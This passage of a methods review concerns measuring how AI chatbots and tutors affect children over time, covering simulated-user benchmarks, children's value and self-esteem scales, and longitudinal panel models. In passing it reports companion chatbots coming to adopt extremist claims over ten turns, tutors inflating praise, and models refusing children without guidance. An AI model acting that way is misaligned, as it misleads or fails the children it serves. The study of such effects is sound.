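
Retention falls to about 14% even though the AI is as safe on day 30 as on day 1. It would fall even if the AI improved. An AI with a 90% chance of scoring 4 on day 1 and a 95% chance on every later day would end the month with retention of about 30%.

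This measure is flawed because it compares a single day with an average. A good first day is partly luck, so later days tend to be closer to average. If an AI's scores varied evenly around a steady average, its first day would beat that average about half the time, and retention would end near 50%. The reported figures of 37.5% to 55.6% would therefore not be surprising even if the models didn't change at all.

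This would also explain why some of the best performers have poor retention, since a high first score has more room to fall than to rise. GPT-5 had the highest overall safety score but the second-lowest retention, 43.1%. An unchanging AI that scored 4 on five days out of six and 3 on the sixth would end with a retention of 17%, the same as the models' figure for normative reinforcement.

Shen and colleagues draw two other conclusions from the same curves. They say that a stable estimate of risk takes about 20 days, or 140 turns, because retention fell by only 1.39 percentage points after that. But with *p* = 0.8, the curve for an unchanging AI also flattens, falling by about one point between day 20 and day 30. Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests are most misleading for adolescents, whose curve was the lowest on average over the month. Differences in how much the scores vary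 from day to day could also produce that result.

The models may still have changed over the month, but retention would fall either way, so the claim of accumulating risk is unproven. The average scores don't have this problem, and a 2.47 for scaffolding is concerning whether or not it got worse.

Shen and colleagues could use their existing data to settle whether scores declined. They could plot the average score for each day and fit a line through it, allowing each simulated month its own starting level. The line would be flat for the unchanging AI. They could also shuffle the 30 scores within each month many times and recalculate retention each time. If the real curve fell no further than the shuffled ones, its fall would not be evidence of decline. Both analyses should use the scores from before the judge's backward corrections, in which a later day can lower an earlier day's score by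 a point. Early days have more days after them and so more chances to lose points, which could hide a real decline.

A real decline could still have two causes. The AI's behavior might have changed, or the simulated girl might have become harder to handle as her anxiety grew. To find out which, researchers could give her messages from day 30 to a fresh copy of the AI with no memory of her. If the fresh copy scored just as badly, her messages would be the more likely cause.

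### Following the average over longer conversations

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, fitted such a line, though only over five turns. A model played a child aged 7 to 11 who kept asking follow-up questions about something, such as a phrase used by older pupils. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on qualities such as emotional support and suitability for the child's age. Quality declined overall, most steeply in several smaller models, while the stronger models stayed nearly level. Telling a model that it was talking to a child raised its scores but didn't significantly slow the decline. Quality fell mainly because replies became less supportive and more often refused to help without offering guidance, not because they became more harmful.

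Arif and colleagues also report a "peak drop", which is the first reply's score minus the lowest later score. This has the same flaw as retention, because the lowest of four scores tends to be lower than a typical first score. If each reply scored 5 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise, the average peak drop would be 0.24 even if the replies didn't get worse over time.

In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests on extremism, people played the users in ten-turn conversations. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) reports that average risk among the nine mainstream systems rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth, on a scale from 1 to 5. Because this compares two averages, a lucky first turn can't produce the rise in the way it can with retention.

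| System | Change in average risk, turn 1 to turn 10 |
|---|---|
| Nomi (companion) | +1.5 |
| Replika (companion) | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek | +0.5 |
| ChatGPT | +0.3 |
| Llama | +0.3 |
| Grok | +0.1 |
| Claude | 0.0 |

Each figure comes from only 18 conversations, so the small differences mean little. Nomi's rise is large. In some conversations, Nomi rejected an extremist claim early but had adopted it by the tenth turn.

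The later prompts may have been harder, however. Every conversation on a given topic opened with the same two prompts, but after that the analysts could write their own and press on any weakness they noticed. A system that showed a weakness may therefore have faced harder prompts than one that didn't. But conversations in which the user was already planning to act scored no worse than those in which the user was only curious, so more extreme prompts alone probably don't explain the rise. Dukić and colleagues also gave the companions "judgement-free" and "edgy" characters, which could have made them more likely to agree with extremist views. The users were not children, and ten turns is only one long chat, so the results suggest what to look for in a children's product but don't show how one would behave.

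Comparing how an AI responds to the same kind of message at different times is one way to avoid the problem of harder prompts. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with real users. In one part of the data, 110 people talked weekly for four weeks with GPT-4.1, which remembered earlier sessions. The researchers sorted the users' messages into five types, such as distress or a request for help, and the replies into seven, then estimated how likely each type of reply was after each type of message. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. A developer could use the same method to check whether a tutor responds differently to a child's wrong answers in the fourth week than in the first.

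### What a simulated child cannot show

Simulation can show how an AI treats a user who talks in a certain way for a month. For the girl's tutor, a developer could code the praise in the first and last weeks and compare the slopes and intercepts, or compare the value profiles. If the tutor became more flattering with a simulated child, it might well do the same with real ones, and the developer would have good reason to investigate before any child used it.

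Simulation can't establish how a real child would change. In Theater-Stage-Judge, a language model raises the girl's separation anxiety based on a conversation. If a simulated girl lost confidence after a month of inflated praise, the developer would have learned only how a language model predicts a girl would react. That prediction may well come from the published experiments on praise, which are probably in the model's training data. The simulation could then appear to confirm Mueller and Dweck's findings even if they were wrong.

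Shen and colleagues present their method as a way to probe AI systems and don't claim that their simulated users represent the population. But the simulated child still has to be realistic enough that the AI replies as it would to a real child.

### Checking simulated children against real transcripts

Simulated users tend to be too easy to talk to. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2, playing the user, averaged 659 when told to be "a human user" and 2,102 when given a detailed persona to match the task. Simulated users also gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and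 reached a similar conclusion about feedback. It also found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

If a simulated child is always pleased with the tutor, the test may miss flattery that a sulking or frustrated child would prompt. The detailed personas in Theater-Stage-Judge may not fix this, since giving GPT-5.2 detailed personas made its simulated users wordier and more forthcoming than real ones.

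Children's speech is also hard to imitate. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compared conversations written by GPT-4 with transcripts of real ones. The vocabulary was similar, but fragments such as "that one" or "um, no" made up 31–46% of real utterances and at most 5% of the synthetic ones for ages five and up. Each synthetic speaker also stayed much closer to what the other had just said. In a small trial, further training on real dialogue brought a model's output closer to natural speech.

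Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*. Their simulated six- to eight-year-olds averaged 4.2 words per utterance, against 4.1 for real children, and were also close in vocabulary and grammar. They say this makes the simulated children plausible but doesn't prove them accurate, because no large collection of conversations between children and AI exists. Children may talk to an AI tutor quite differently from how they talk to their mothers.

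A developer with a children's product could fill that gap, if families agreed to share transcripts. Following the method of Liu and colleagues, the developer would give simulated children the same tasks as the real ones and then compare what both groups wrote. Here are some invented results for a maths tutor:

| Kind of message | Real children | Simulated children |
|---|---|---|
| Just an answer | 55% | 50% |
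| A question about the maths | 25% | 45% |
| Off the subject | 20% | 5% |

Half the sum of the differences is (5 + 20 + 15) / 2 = 20 percentage points. This is the total variation distance, the share of messages that would have to change category for the two groups to match. To judge whether 20 points is large, the developer could split the real children at random into two halves and measure the distance between them. If that distance were only 4 points, the simulated children would clearly be different from the real ones.

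When Liu and colleagues compared the feedback that users gave, this distance was about 45 points for GPT-4o-mini and 7 for UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. UserLM had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from the same collection as its training data. A developer should therefore train a simulated child on some families' transcripts and test it on other families' transcripts.

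Matching the tutor's replies matters even more than matching the children's messages. If the slope of the tutor's praise were 0.1 with real children and 0.4 with simulated ones, the simulation would make the tutor look more informative than it is, even if the messages sounded childlike. If the slopes and intercepts matched in both the first and fourth weeks, the developer could tolerate some unrealistic messages.

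Until such transcripts are available, developers have to rely on judgment. Arif and colleagues asked three people to rate 100 of their simulated child's messages, and the raters found 70% clearly childlike and 4% not childlike at all. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use*, about another child-safety test, says that the test's simulated children may not talk to AI as real ones do. Common Sense Media's *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* describes how staff and child-safety experts hold the conversations themselves, through accounts set to a particular age. This tests something closer to the product a child would use, including any protections the company switches on for younger users. But it is much slower than simulation, and an adult pretending to be seven may be no more convincing than a language model.

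## Measuring values and self-concept in children

Researchers have to measure children's values and self-concept because even a perfect record of a tutor's praise can't show whether the child who heard it has changed. A seven-year-old who is asked what matters most in life may well name a pet, so researchers give young children pictures to sort and tasks to do, and use written questionnaires when they are older.

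### Pictures first, written portraits later

The Picture-Based Value Survey for Children, published in 2010, was the first values questionnaire that children could answer for themselves. *Measuring children's values from around the world* (Döring, 2018), by the survey's lead developer, describes how it works with children aged six to eleven. The child gets 20 pictures, two for each of Schwartz's ten values, with captions such as "to help others" and "to be best". She picks two that are very important to her, four that are important, eight of middling importance, four that are not important and two that are not important at all. Each picture is scored from 5 (very important) to 1 (not important at all), and her score for a value is the average for its two pictures.

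Because the pattern is fixed, every child's 20 scores average 3. This stops a child from calling everything very important, but it also means that one picture can move up only if another moves down. If a tutor makes a girl care more about achievement and changes nothing else, "to be best" moves up, and she may seem to care less about helping people even though she cares just as much as before.

The fixed pattern also makes it hard to say how reliable the survey is. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 in practice and is high when a child's answers to similar questions agree. Many treat 0.7 as the minimum. Forced sorting lowers alpha because one picture can move up only if another moves down. Researchers therefore check whether the values that children rank alike form Schwartz's circle. They did in a Swiss study of 1,342 children by Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and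 colleagues (2025), *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*. The children were six or seven on average when the study began. The result suggests that children as a group understood the pictures, but not how precisely the survey measures any one child. Most researchers combine the ten values into four broader ones to get steadier scores:

- self-enhancement (achievement and power)
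- self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism)
- conservation (tradition, conformity and security)
- openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism)

Small changes in how researchers present the survey can matter. The Swiss team tried a digital version with 303 children, decided it didn't suit the age group and left those results out. Wording can matter too. In *The Motivational Aspect of Children's Delayed Gratification*, the experimenter asked seven-year-olds how they would like to be in the future, whereas the Swiss children thought about their goals. The two questions could get different answers, since a girl who hides her mistakes today could sincerely want to be honest when she grows up. A study should therefore use the same wording every year.

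Children who can't read can take an animated survey from age five. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the child watches short clips in 21 sets of five and picks the clip in each set that is most like her and the one that is least like her. Each clip appears five times. A clip she picks as most like her three times and least like her once scores (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4. A child who watches every clip each time it appears sits through 105 viewings, which is a lot for a five-year-old.

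Adolescents can take the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which researchers also give to language models. Some teenagers say they resemble everyone it describes, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from their scores, as in *Values and National Identification in Minority and Majority Youth*. Among Chinese adolescents, *The Benefits of Self-Transcendence* reports alphas of 0.73 to 0.78 for the four broad values. A study that follows children from seven to thirteen would have to switch from a picture-based measure to this questionnaire. Researchers should give both at age 10 or 11, when children can do either, so that they don't mistake the effect of switching measures for a change in the child.

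### What children think of themselves

Each item on Susan Harter and Robin Pike's picture scale, for ages four to seven, shows two children, such as one who is good at puzzles and one who isn't. The child being tested says which one is more like her, and then whether she is a lot or a little like that one. Each answer scores from 1 to 4. *Development and psychometric properties of the short Polish version of the Pictorial Scale* tested a 12-item version on 344 children. This version gives one score for competence and one for acceptance, meaning how well the child gets on with friends and how much her mother does with her.

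Older children can read questionnaires. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Harter's Self-Perception Profile for Children* summarises a 36-item questionnaire with separate scores for areas such as schoolwork and friendships. Other scales measure only self-esteem, meaning how children feel about themselves overall. Wood, Griffin and colleagues (2021) simplified a well-known adult scale and gave it to 711 English schoolchildren (*Modification of the Rosenberg Scale to Assess Self-Esteem in Children*). *The effectiveness of the serious game "Broodles" for siblings of children* describes a three-question Dutch version of Harter's self-worth scale. Brummelman and colleagues used a four-question scale before their virtual-reality experiment on praise.

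| Scale | Ages | What the child does | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harter and Pike's pictures (short Polish version) | 4–7 | Picks the pictured child who is more like them | 0.61–0.65 |
| Harter's self-worth scale (short Dutch version) | 6–8 | Answers questions such as "Are you happy with whom you are?" | 0.65–0.69 |
| Harter's full profile | 6–12 | Answers 36 questions about six areas | 0.71–0.91 |
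| Rosenberg's scale (child version) | 7–12 | Rates ten statements from "very true" to "definitely not true" | 0.76–0.79 |
| Lifespan Self-Esteem Scale | 8–12 | Answers four questions from "really sad" to "really happy" | 0.73 |

A study using a scale with an alpha of 0.65 needs about 50% more children than one using a perfectly reliable scale to detect the same effect. Random error in the answers widens the spread of children's scores, so a true effect of 0.20 shows up as about 0.20 × √0.65, or 0.16.

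Developers also can't assume that a scale's published reliability will hold for their own users. A self-esteem scale with smiley faces had an alpha of 0.95 in its original study but only 0.56 in the Polish one. Heritage, Mancini and colleagues (2020), in *Measure reliability of the Perceived Competence and Social Acceptance for Children Scale*, found signs that verbal ability affected how five-year-olds answered Harter and Pike's questions about competence. A talkative AI that improved children's language might therefore change their competence scores without changing their opinion of themselves.

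### Asking whether ability can change

Researchers who study praise also want to know whether a child thinks ability can grow. The standard questions use the word "intelligence", which many children don't understand until they are eight or nine. In *A Growth Mindset Scale for Young Children (GM-C)*, Muradoglu, Porter and colleagues (2024) told four- to six-year-olds about characters such as Jamie, who is not very good at maths. They asked whether Jamie would always be this way, and how sure the child was. A child who was really sure she would scored 0, and one who was really sure she wouldn't scored 1. In the story, Jamie then moved to a faraway school where she practised a lot of maths, and the child said how good she was when she left.

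Similar stories covered spelling and drawing. Answers to related questions agreed well, with alphas of 0.70 to 0.90. But when 119 of the children answered again about a month later, their two scores correlated at 0.72 for whether practice improves low ability and only 0.38 for whether low ability lasts. The question about whether Jamie will always be bad at maths is therefore a poor way to track one child, though it may still be useful for comparing large groups.

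### Watching what children do

A child can say that she loves a challenge and then pick the easy puzzle. In one task, Muradoglu and colleagues had children choose between a box of puzzles they would learn a lot from but might get wrong and a box they would find easy. Children who thought that low ability could improve were more likely to choose the hard box. The odds were about six times as high for children with the highest possible score on this belief as for those with the lowest, although the plausible range runs from 2 to 21 times.

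The same beliefs didn't predict persistence. In one test, children tried to match rotated shapes, but the experimenters always left out the right answer. The children then said whether they wanted to stop, do a few more or do "a whole bunch more". Another test used a pretend story about a teacher criticising a painting. Both tests recorded only what children said they would do, so they may have missed a link with actual persistence. Timing how long a child works on a hard puzzle would measure persistence more directly, though a child who keeps working on an impossible puzzle isn't necessarily wiser than one who soon asks for help.

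Sharing is simple to test. A researcher gives a child ten stickers, then looks away while the child decides how many to put in an envelope for another child who has none. The number of stickers the child gives is the score, though it also depends on how much the child likes stickers.

Honesty is harder to measure, because a child who knows that someone is checking has a reason to be honest. Mueller and Dweck compared the scores that children reported in private with their real ones. A less intrusive method is to have each child roll a die alone and claim a prize for a six. Honest children would report a six about 17% of the time. If 38 of 100 tutor users report a six, and every child who rolled one said so, then about 21 of the other 83 lied, or roughly a quarter. The researcher learns how honest the group was without catching anyone, but can't link the result to the praise a particular child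 received. The study also needs a comparison group, because some children lie whether or not they have a tutor.

A researcher can test whether a child will admit an error by marking one of her wrong answers as correct and noting whether she speaks up. This works only if she knows the answer is wrong, so the researcher should ask her about it afterwards and count only children who can spot the mistake. To measure help-seeking, the researcher can include a problem that is too hard for the child and record whether she asks for help, guesses or leaves it blank.

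Each task measures a child's behavior at only one moment, and she may behave differently with a stranger than with her teacher. A developer who wants to claim a change in honesty therefore needs to test children in at least two situations, one of them with no screen present.

### When values and behaviour disagree

Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues compared children's answers to picture surveys with their teachers' ratings of the children's behaviour, using statements such as "Is very competitive in class". Over four surveys in 2021 and 2022, the children rated success and status as much less important over time, but their teachers saw slightly more competitive behaviour.

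The children may have learned that wanting to be the best sounds boastful, and changed what they said but not what they wanted. The teachers may also have judged each child against classmates, in which case their ratings would change little if the whole class became less competitive. Teacher ratings could therefore miss an AI tutor's influence entirely if every child in the class used it.

Values and behaviour were still related, but weakly. A child who scored one point higher than classmates on self-enhancement, which is a large gap, scored only 0.08 points higher on competitive behaviour in the next survey. Behaviour predicted later values about as well as values predicted later behaviour. This may be because children work out what they care about partly by noticing what they do. If so, an AI could change a value by creating a habit. A girl who gets used to hiding work she is unsure about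 may later decide that looking clever matters to her. Something else, such as her parents' influence, could also produce both the habit and the value.

### When the question changes and the value doesn't

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups or at different ages. Suppose researchers ask the same children at seven and again at twelve to rate from 1 to 6 how much they are like a girl in three short portraits. The questionnaire is invariant across those ages if the ratings measure the same thing in the same way both times.

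| Portrait | Age 7 | Age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to do well at school | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| She likes to show people what she can do | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| She wants to be the best | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Average | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The whole 0.6 fall in the average achievement score comes from one portrait, so the children may be just as ambitious as before. Perhaps at seven they took "be the best" to mean doing your best, and at twelve they took it to mean beating your friends.

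Researchers test for this in stages, checking first whether the same questions go together at both ages, and then whether each question is as closely tied to the value at one age as at the other. To compare averages, they also need scalar invariance, which means that children who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whatever their age. The portrait about being the best would fail that test. The test detects questions whose answers shift relative to the others, so it could miss a change in meaning that affected all three equally. Researchers should also ask some children to explain the questions in their own words.

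The Polish version of Harter and Pike's scale failed the test for scalar invariance between ages four to five and six to seven. Older children rated themselves as more competent, but that may be partly because the questions worked differently for them. Muradoglu and colleagues' stories passed the test across ages four, five and six. Wood and colleagues checked whether their self-esteem scale worked the same way for boys and girls, but not whether it did so across ages. Its statement "I feel that I'm as good as everyone else" might make a seven-year-old think of being well behaved and an eleven-year-old think of exam results.

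Children's surroundings can also lead them to misread a picture. One picture in Döring's survey represents concern for everyone by showing people from different countries holding hands. Children in a Brazilian focus group were used to people looking different from one another, so they saw a baby, a grandmother and someone in a bathrobe, all friends of the main character. In response, Döring's team added a globe to the picture.

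An AI could also change how children understand a question. A girl whose tutor calls every answer brilliant may come to think that "brilliant" just means "finished". If she then agrees that she is brilliant at maths, she may not think any more highly of herself than before. Researchers should test whether questions mean the same to tutor users and non-users of the same age. If the meanings match, a change in meaning between the ages of seven and twelve is less of a problem, because it affects both groups alike.

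### How values and self-esteem change anyway

Children's values change a good deal without AI. The table shows the average scores in the Swiss study, where 0 is the midpoint. The last column is the change divided by the spread of children's scores in the first survey.

| Broad value | First survey | Fourth survey | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | −0.38 | −0.79 | −0.6 |
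| Self-transcendence | 0.42 | 0.58 | +0.3 |
| Openness to change | −0.03 | 0.09 | +0.3 |
| Conservation | −0.01 | 0.04 | +0.1 |

If every child had started using an AI tutor after the first survey, its developer could have wrongly credited the tutor with making children kinder and less concerned with status. The drift can also hide a harmful effect. Suppose self-enhancement fell by 0.41 among children without a tutor and by 0.31 among those with one. Although children with a tutor became less concerned with status, the tutor might have left them more concerned with it than they would otherwise have been.

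The way children's values drift in one country is only a rough guide to how they drift in another, so a developer needs its own comparison group. *Middle childhood development in personal values* followed 298 children through four yearly surveys, starting at about age seven. Three of the broad values changed in the same direction as in the Swiss study, but conservation fell. The Swiss children had just started school and had new rules to learn, and the two studies also differed in length and in the children's ages.

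Averages can also change while children keep the same ranking among their peers. In *Middle childhood development in personal values*, children's rankings became more stable as they got older. Self-worth may be fairly stable too. *Reliability of the Harter Self-Perception Profile for Children* (Granleese and Joseph, 1994) found a correlation of 0.61 between scores at ages eight and eleven. But the study tested only 24 children, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

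In 13 groups totalling 7,126 young people, Daniel and colleagues found that values changed more in those whose values fitted together poorly at first, such as a child who put both obedience and independence at the top. These children might be more open to an AI's influence. However, a child who answers carelessly would also give inconsistent answers at first and different ones the next time, so some of the link may come from noise.

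Self-esteem seems to fall during these years. Wood and colleagues found that boys aged nine and ten scored about 0.6 standard deviations lower than boys aged seven and eight, and girls about 0.4 lower. They compared different children at a single point, and older children may read the statements differently. Still, if the girl with the maths tutor thinks less of herself at ten than she did at seven, she may be following a common pattern.

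### Problems particular to AI

A child can learn an AI's phrases without adopting the value behind them. Suppose a tutor often tells a girl that mistakes help her brain grow. When a researcher asks her about mistakes, she repeats the phrase, then hides a page of crossed-out sums in her bag. If the researcher scored only her answer, the tutor would appear to have taught her the value.

Existing methods offer some protection. In a story used by Muradoglu and colleagues, Jamie practises because she changed schools, not because she decided to work hard, since the researchers expected a story about effort to prompt the "right" answer. *Children perpetuate competence-based inequality when they help peers* used only statements that ability is fixed, such as "To be honest, I don't think I can really change how smart I am", for a similar reason. A developer can also search its logs for the phrases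 the tutor uses most and keep them out of the questionnaire, or ask children to apply an idea to something the tutor never discusses, such as a friend who keeps falling off her bike. Repeating a phrase may be a first step towards believing it, so researchers should record repetition separately rather than dismiss it.

An AI interviewer would be cheap but could change children's answers. A child might admit more to a machine that can't be disappointed in her, or give it the kind of answer her tutor usually praises. If only tutor users adjusted their answers this way, the difference would look like a change in their values. A developer could check for this by randomly assigning both users and non-users to a human or an AI interviewer who asks the same questions. Until someone has done this check with the questionnaire in use, a human interviewer who doesn't know which children have the tutor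 is safer.

Some changes may not fit any existing scale. A child who grows up with an AI tutor that is always patient might expect the same of her friends, or feel uneasy when nobody comments on her work. Schwartz's ten values cover neither well. Researchers could interview a small group of children, parents and teachers about what seems different, turn the most common answers into questions, and test those questions on different children. If they used the same children to find a change and to confirm it, they could easily mistake a coincidence for an effect.

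### A set of measures for ages seven to ten

For the girl's tutor, a developer could use six measures each year from age seven to ten. Children can manage the picture survey at all these ages, so the developer would not need to switch questionnaires halfway.

| Measure | Reason to include it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Picture survey, on paper with a human researcher | Covers ten values, so it may catch a change nobody predicted | Only two pictures for each value |
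| Child version of Rosenberg's scale | Measures self-worth with ten short statements | May not mean the same at seven and ten |
| Stories about Jamie and others with low ability | Show whether the child thinks ability can grow, without asking about her own | Some answers change a lot within a month |
| Choice of easy or hard puzzles, then a very hard one | Shows whether she avoids difficulty, gives up or asks for help | One session may catch her on a bad day |
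| Choice of which finished work to show an adult | Tests whether she hides mistakes, which is what worries her parents | New, so it needs a trial first |
| Teacher's ratings of classroom behaviour | Cover weeks of ordinary life away from the tutor | The teacher may compare her with classmates |

The set leaves out Harter's full profile because 36 more questions would tire a seven-year-old. The questions about schoolwork would be worth adding if a trial showed that children could cope with them. The set also leaves out a measure of sharing, because there is no strong reason to expect a maths tutor's praise to change how much children share, and the picture survey covers concern for others.

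The developer should name one main outcome before collecting data. If each of six unrelated measures has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. For this tutor, the best main outcome is probably whether children hide their mistakes. It matters to parents, and a child can't do well on it just by repeating what the tutor says.

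## Following the same children over years

A developer that gives several hundred children the same six measures every year from age seven to ten has a panel study with four surveys. It can then check whether heavy praise came before or after a change in a child. But praise can come before a change without causing it, and researchers on parenting and media have argued for decades about how far repeated surveys can show what caused a change.

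### Predicting each year from the year before

Suppose the developer wants to know whether inflated praise makes children doubt themselves. The traditional tool is the cross-lagged model. It predicts a child's self-doubt from her self-doubt a year earlier and the praise she was hearing then, and it predicts praise in the same way:

- self-doubt next year = *a* × self-doubt now + *b* × praise now + everything else
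- praise next year = *c* × praise now + *d* × self-doubt now + everything else

The numbers *a* and *c* measure how much children keep their places relative to one another, and *b* and *d* are the cross-lagged effects. If *b* is 0.10, a child who heard one standard deviation more praise than an equally doubtful child will, on average, be a tenth of a standard deviation more doubtful a year later. If *d* is above zero, doubtful children go on to hear more praise.

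Adjusting for children's earlier scores affects the result. Children in Tokyo who said at age ten that adults praised them for helping others had fewer depressive symptoms at 12, but they had also had fewer at ten. When Nagaoka, Tomoshige and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences (*Being Praised for Prosocial Behaviors Longitudinally Reduces Depressive Symptoms in Early Adolescents*, 2022), the gap shrank from 0.57 to 0.44 points on a 26-point scale.

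### Stable differences between children

Adjusting for last year's score is not enough if children differ in lasting ways. Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the model then mixes stable differences between children with changes within a child. Researchers who use it can find an effect that doesn't exist, or get the direction of a real one wrong.

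Their alternative, the random-intercept model, splits every score into three parts:

score = group mean + the child's stable level + a temporary deviation

Say the girl scores 59 for self-doubt at age nine, when the children in the study average 50. Over the four surveys she is typically 6 points above average, so her deviation that year is +3. The model splits her praise scores in the same way and then applies the cross-lagged equations only to the deviations. It therefore tests whether a child doubts herself more than is usual for her after a year in which she heard more praise than is usual for her.

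This comparison cancels out anything about the girl that stays constant and has a constant effect on her scores. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* points out that this includes things nobody measured.

The two models give different results in this invented case. An anxious temperament makes some children both doubt themselves and seek reassurance, so their tutor praises them more. The praise has no effect on self-doubt. Children's stable levels of praise and self-doubt account for two-thirds of the variation in each measure and correlate at 0.6. Deviations from those levels are random.

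Praise in any year then correlates with self-doubt in any year at 0.6 × 0.67, or 0.40. Self-doubt correlates with itself a year later at 0.67. From these correlations, the cross-lagged model calculates:

*b* = (0.40 − 0.67 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) = 0.16

By a common benchmark for these models, an effect above 0.12 is large. The developer would conclude that praise causes self-doubt, although it has no effect. The model produces this error because one year's score measures a child's anxiety only roughly. The amount of praise she attracts also indicates how anxious she is, so it helps to predict next year's self-doubt.

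Now suppose that praise really does help, and that a year of unusually heavy praise lowers self-doubt slightly the next year. With enough children, the models would give these results:

| True effect of a year with more praise than usual | Cross-lagged model | Random-intercept model |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.16 | 0 |
| Lowers self-doubt (−0.20) | +0.08 | −0.20 |

In the second row, the cross-lagged model blames the praise for a problem that it was easing.

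The assumption that two-thirds of the variation is stable is realistic. In *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour*, stable differences between adolescents made up 65–71% of the variation in attachment, empathy, gratitude and helpful behaviour. Real estimates also tend to shrink when researchers switch to a random-intercept model. *Dynamic development of psychological resources among parents and primary caregivers* examined whether resilience and a drive for personal growth strengthen each other in Chinese adults who look after young children. The cross-lagged effects fell from 0.14–0.18 to 0.07–0.11 in the random-intercept model, and two of the four could easily have been due to chance.

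### What the newer model misses

*Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (Lucas, 2023) sides firmly with Hamaker and colleagues. Ulrich Orth and colleagues defended the older model in 2021, partly by arguing that researchers often want to compare children with one another. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a web page for users of the random-intercept model, says that many of Orth and colleagues' conclusions are incorrect.

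The critics are right that the older model can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of temperament. But the newer model is poorly suited to measuring an influence that builds up over years. Suppose the tutor has praised a girl heavily and evenly since she was six, and this has slowly made her doubt herself more. By the time the surveys begin, that effect is part of her stable level of self-doubt, which the model removes along with her temperament. A result of zero would therefore mean only that year-to-year changes in praise made no difference, and years of steady praise could still have had an effect. The developer can reduce this problem by measuring children before they first use the tutor and by comparing how steeply self-doubt rises in different children.

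The model also does not remove causes that change during the study. If a girl's parents separate when she is eight, she may spend more time with the tutor and also lose confidence, and both changes may last for a couple of years. Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, used simulations to show that such a shared influence can create a false effect. They then reanalysed data on self-esteem and problem eating in 1,856 Dutch teenagers. Depending on the analysis, higher-than-usual self-esteem predicted a later fall in problem eating, a later rise, or no change. They conclude that the effects reported earlier may have been artefacts, and suggest checking any result with a simpler analysis that subtracts each person's average from their scores.

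A third difficulty is measurement error. The child version of Rosenberg's self-esteem scale has an alpha of about 0.76, so roughly 24% of the variation in scores is random error. If 67% of the variation is stable, the deviations make up the other 33%, of which 24 points are error and only 9 are real change from year to year. A true effect of 0.20 on the deviations would then show up as about 0.11, and the developer would need nearly four times as many children to detect it.

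The random-intercept model needs at least three surveys, as *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* explains. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites work showing that the model can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four. Yearly surveys from age seven to ten would give four, which is just enough.

A developer can analyse the same data in many defensible ways. Three measures of exposure, four outcomes, two models and four sets of background factors give 3 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 96 analyses. Even if the tutor had no effect, about five of them would be statistically significant on average, and the developer could publish a reassuring or an alarming one without fabricating any data. The developer should name its main outcome and main analysis in advance, then run all 96 and report every result. If 90 of them find an effect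 in the same direction, the choice of analysis hardly matters. If the direction depends on which background factors are included, the data can't show which way the tutor affected children.

### Decades of research on television

Media researchers have followed some children for much longer than anyone has followed users of AI. Rowell Huesmann and colleagues measured how much violent television American children watched between the ages of six and ten and traced them about 15 years later. *Longitudinal relations between children's exposure to TV violence* (2003) used records for 450 of them and interviews for 329. It found a significant link between watching violent television as a child and aggression as an adult in both sexes. These children grew up in the 1970s and 1980s, and earlier studies of children who grew up in the 1960s had found a significant link only in boys.

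*Television viewing and aggressive behavior during adolescence and adulthood* (2002) followed 707 people over 17 years. Those who watched more television in adolescence and early adulthood were more likely to commit aggressive acts later. The link remained after adjustment for earlier aggression, childhood neglect, family income, neighbourhood violence, parents' education and psychiatric disorders. Most studies of AI adjust for background factors much less thoroughly, though unmeasured factors could still explain the link. The study also recorded hours of viewing but not content, so any effect might come from violent programmes or from viewers spending less time on other activities.

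Critics have focused on the size of such effects. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* counts just over two dozen studies that followed young players of violent video games. Their results conflict, and pooled correlations with later aggression are typically below 0.10. The critics also say that journals' preference for positive results made researchers too confident about the short-term experiments.

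A correlation of 0.10 means that about 53% of the half who play more would be more aggressive than the typical young person, compared with 47% of the half who play less. That difference is too small to detect in an individual child and easy to miss in a study. With 329 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.11 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.10 more than half the time and overstate it the rest of the time. This may explain some of the conflict between studies, and a developer that follows only a few hundred children can expect the same problem.

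Aggression is a behaviour, but the maths tutor might influence how a child sees the world. Cultivation research is closer to that kind of influence. It began with George Gerbner's idea that television shapes viewers less through any single programme than through patterns that recur across thousands of hours. For example, a heavy viewer of crime dramas and news may come to think that strangers are dangerous. The worry about a tutor that praises everything follows similar reasoning.

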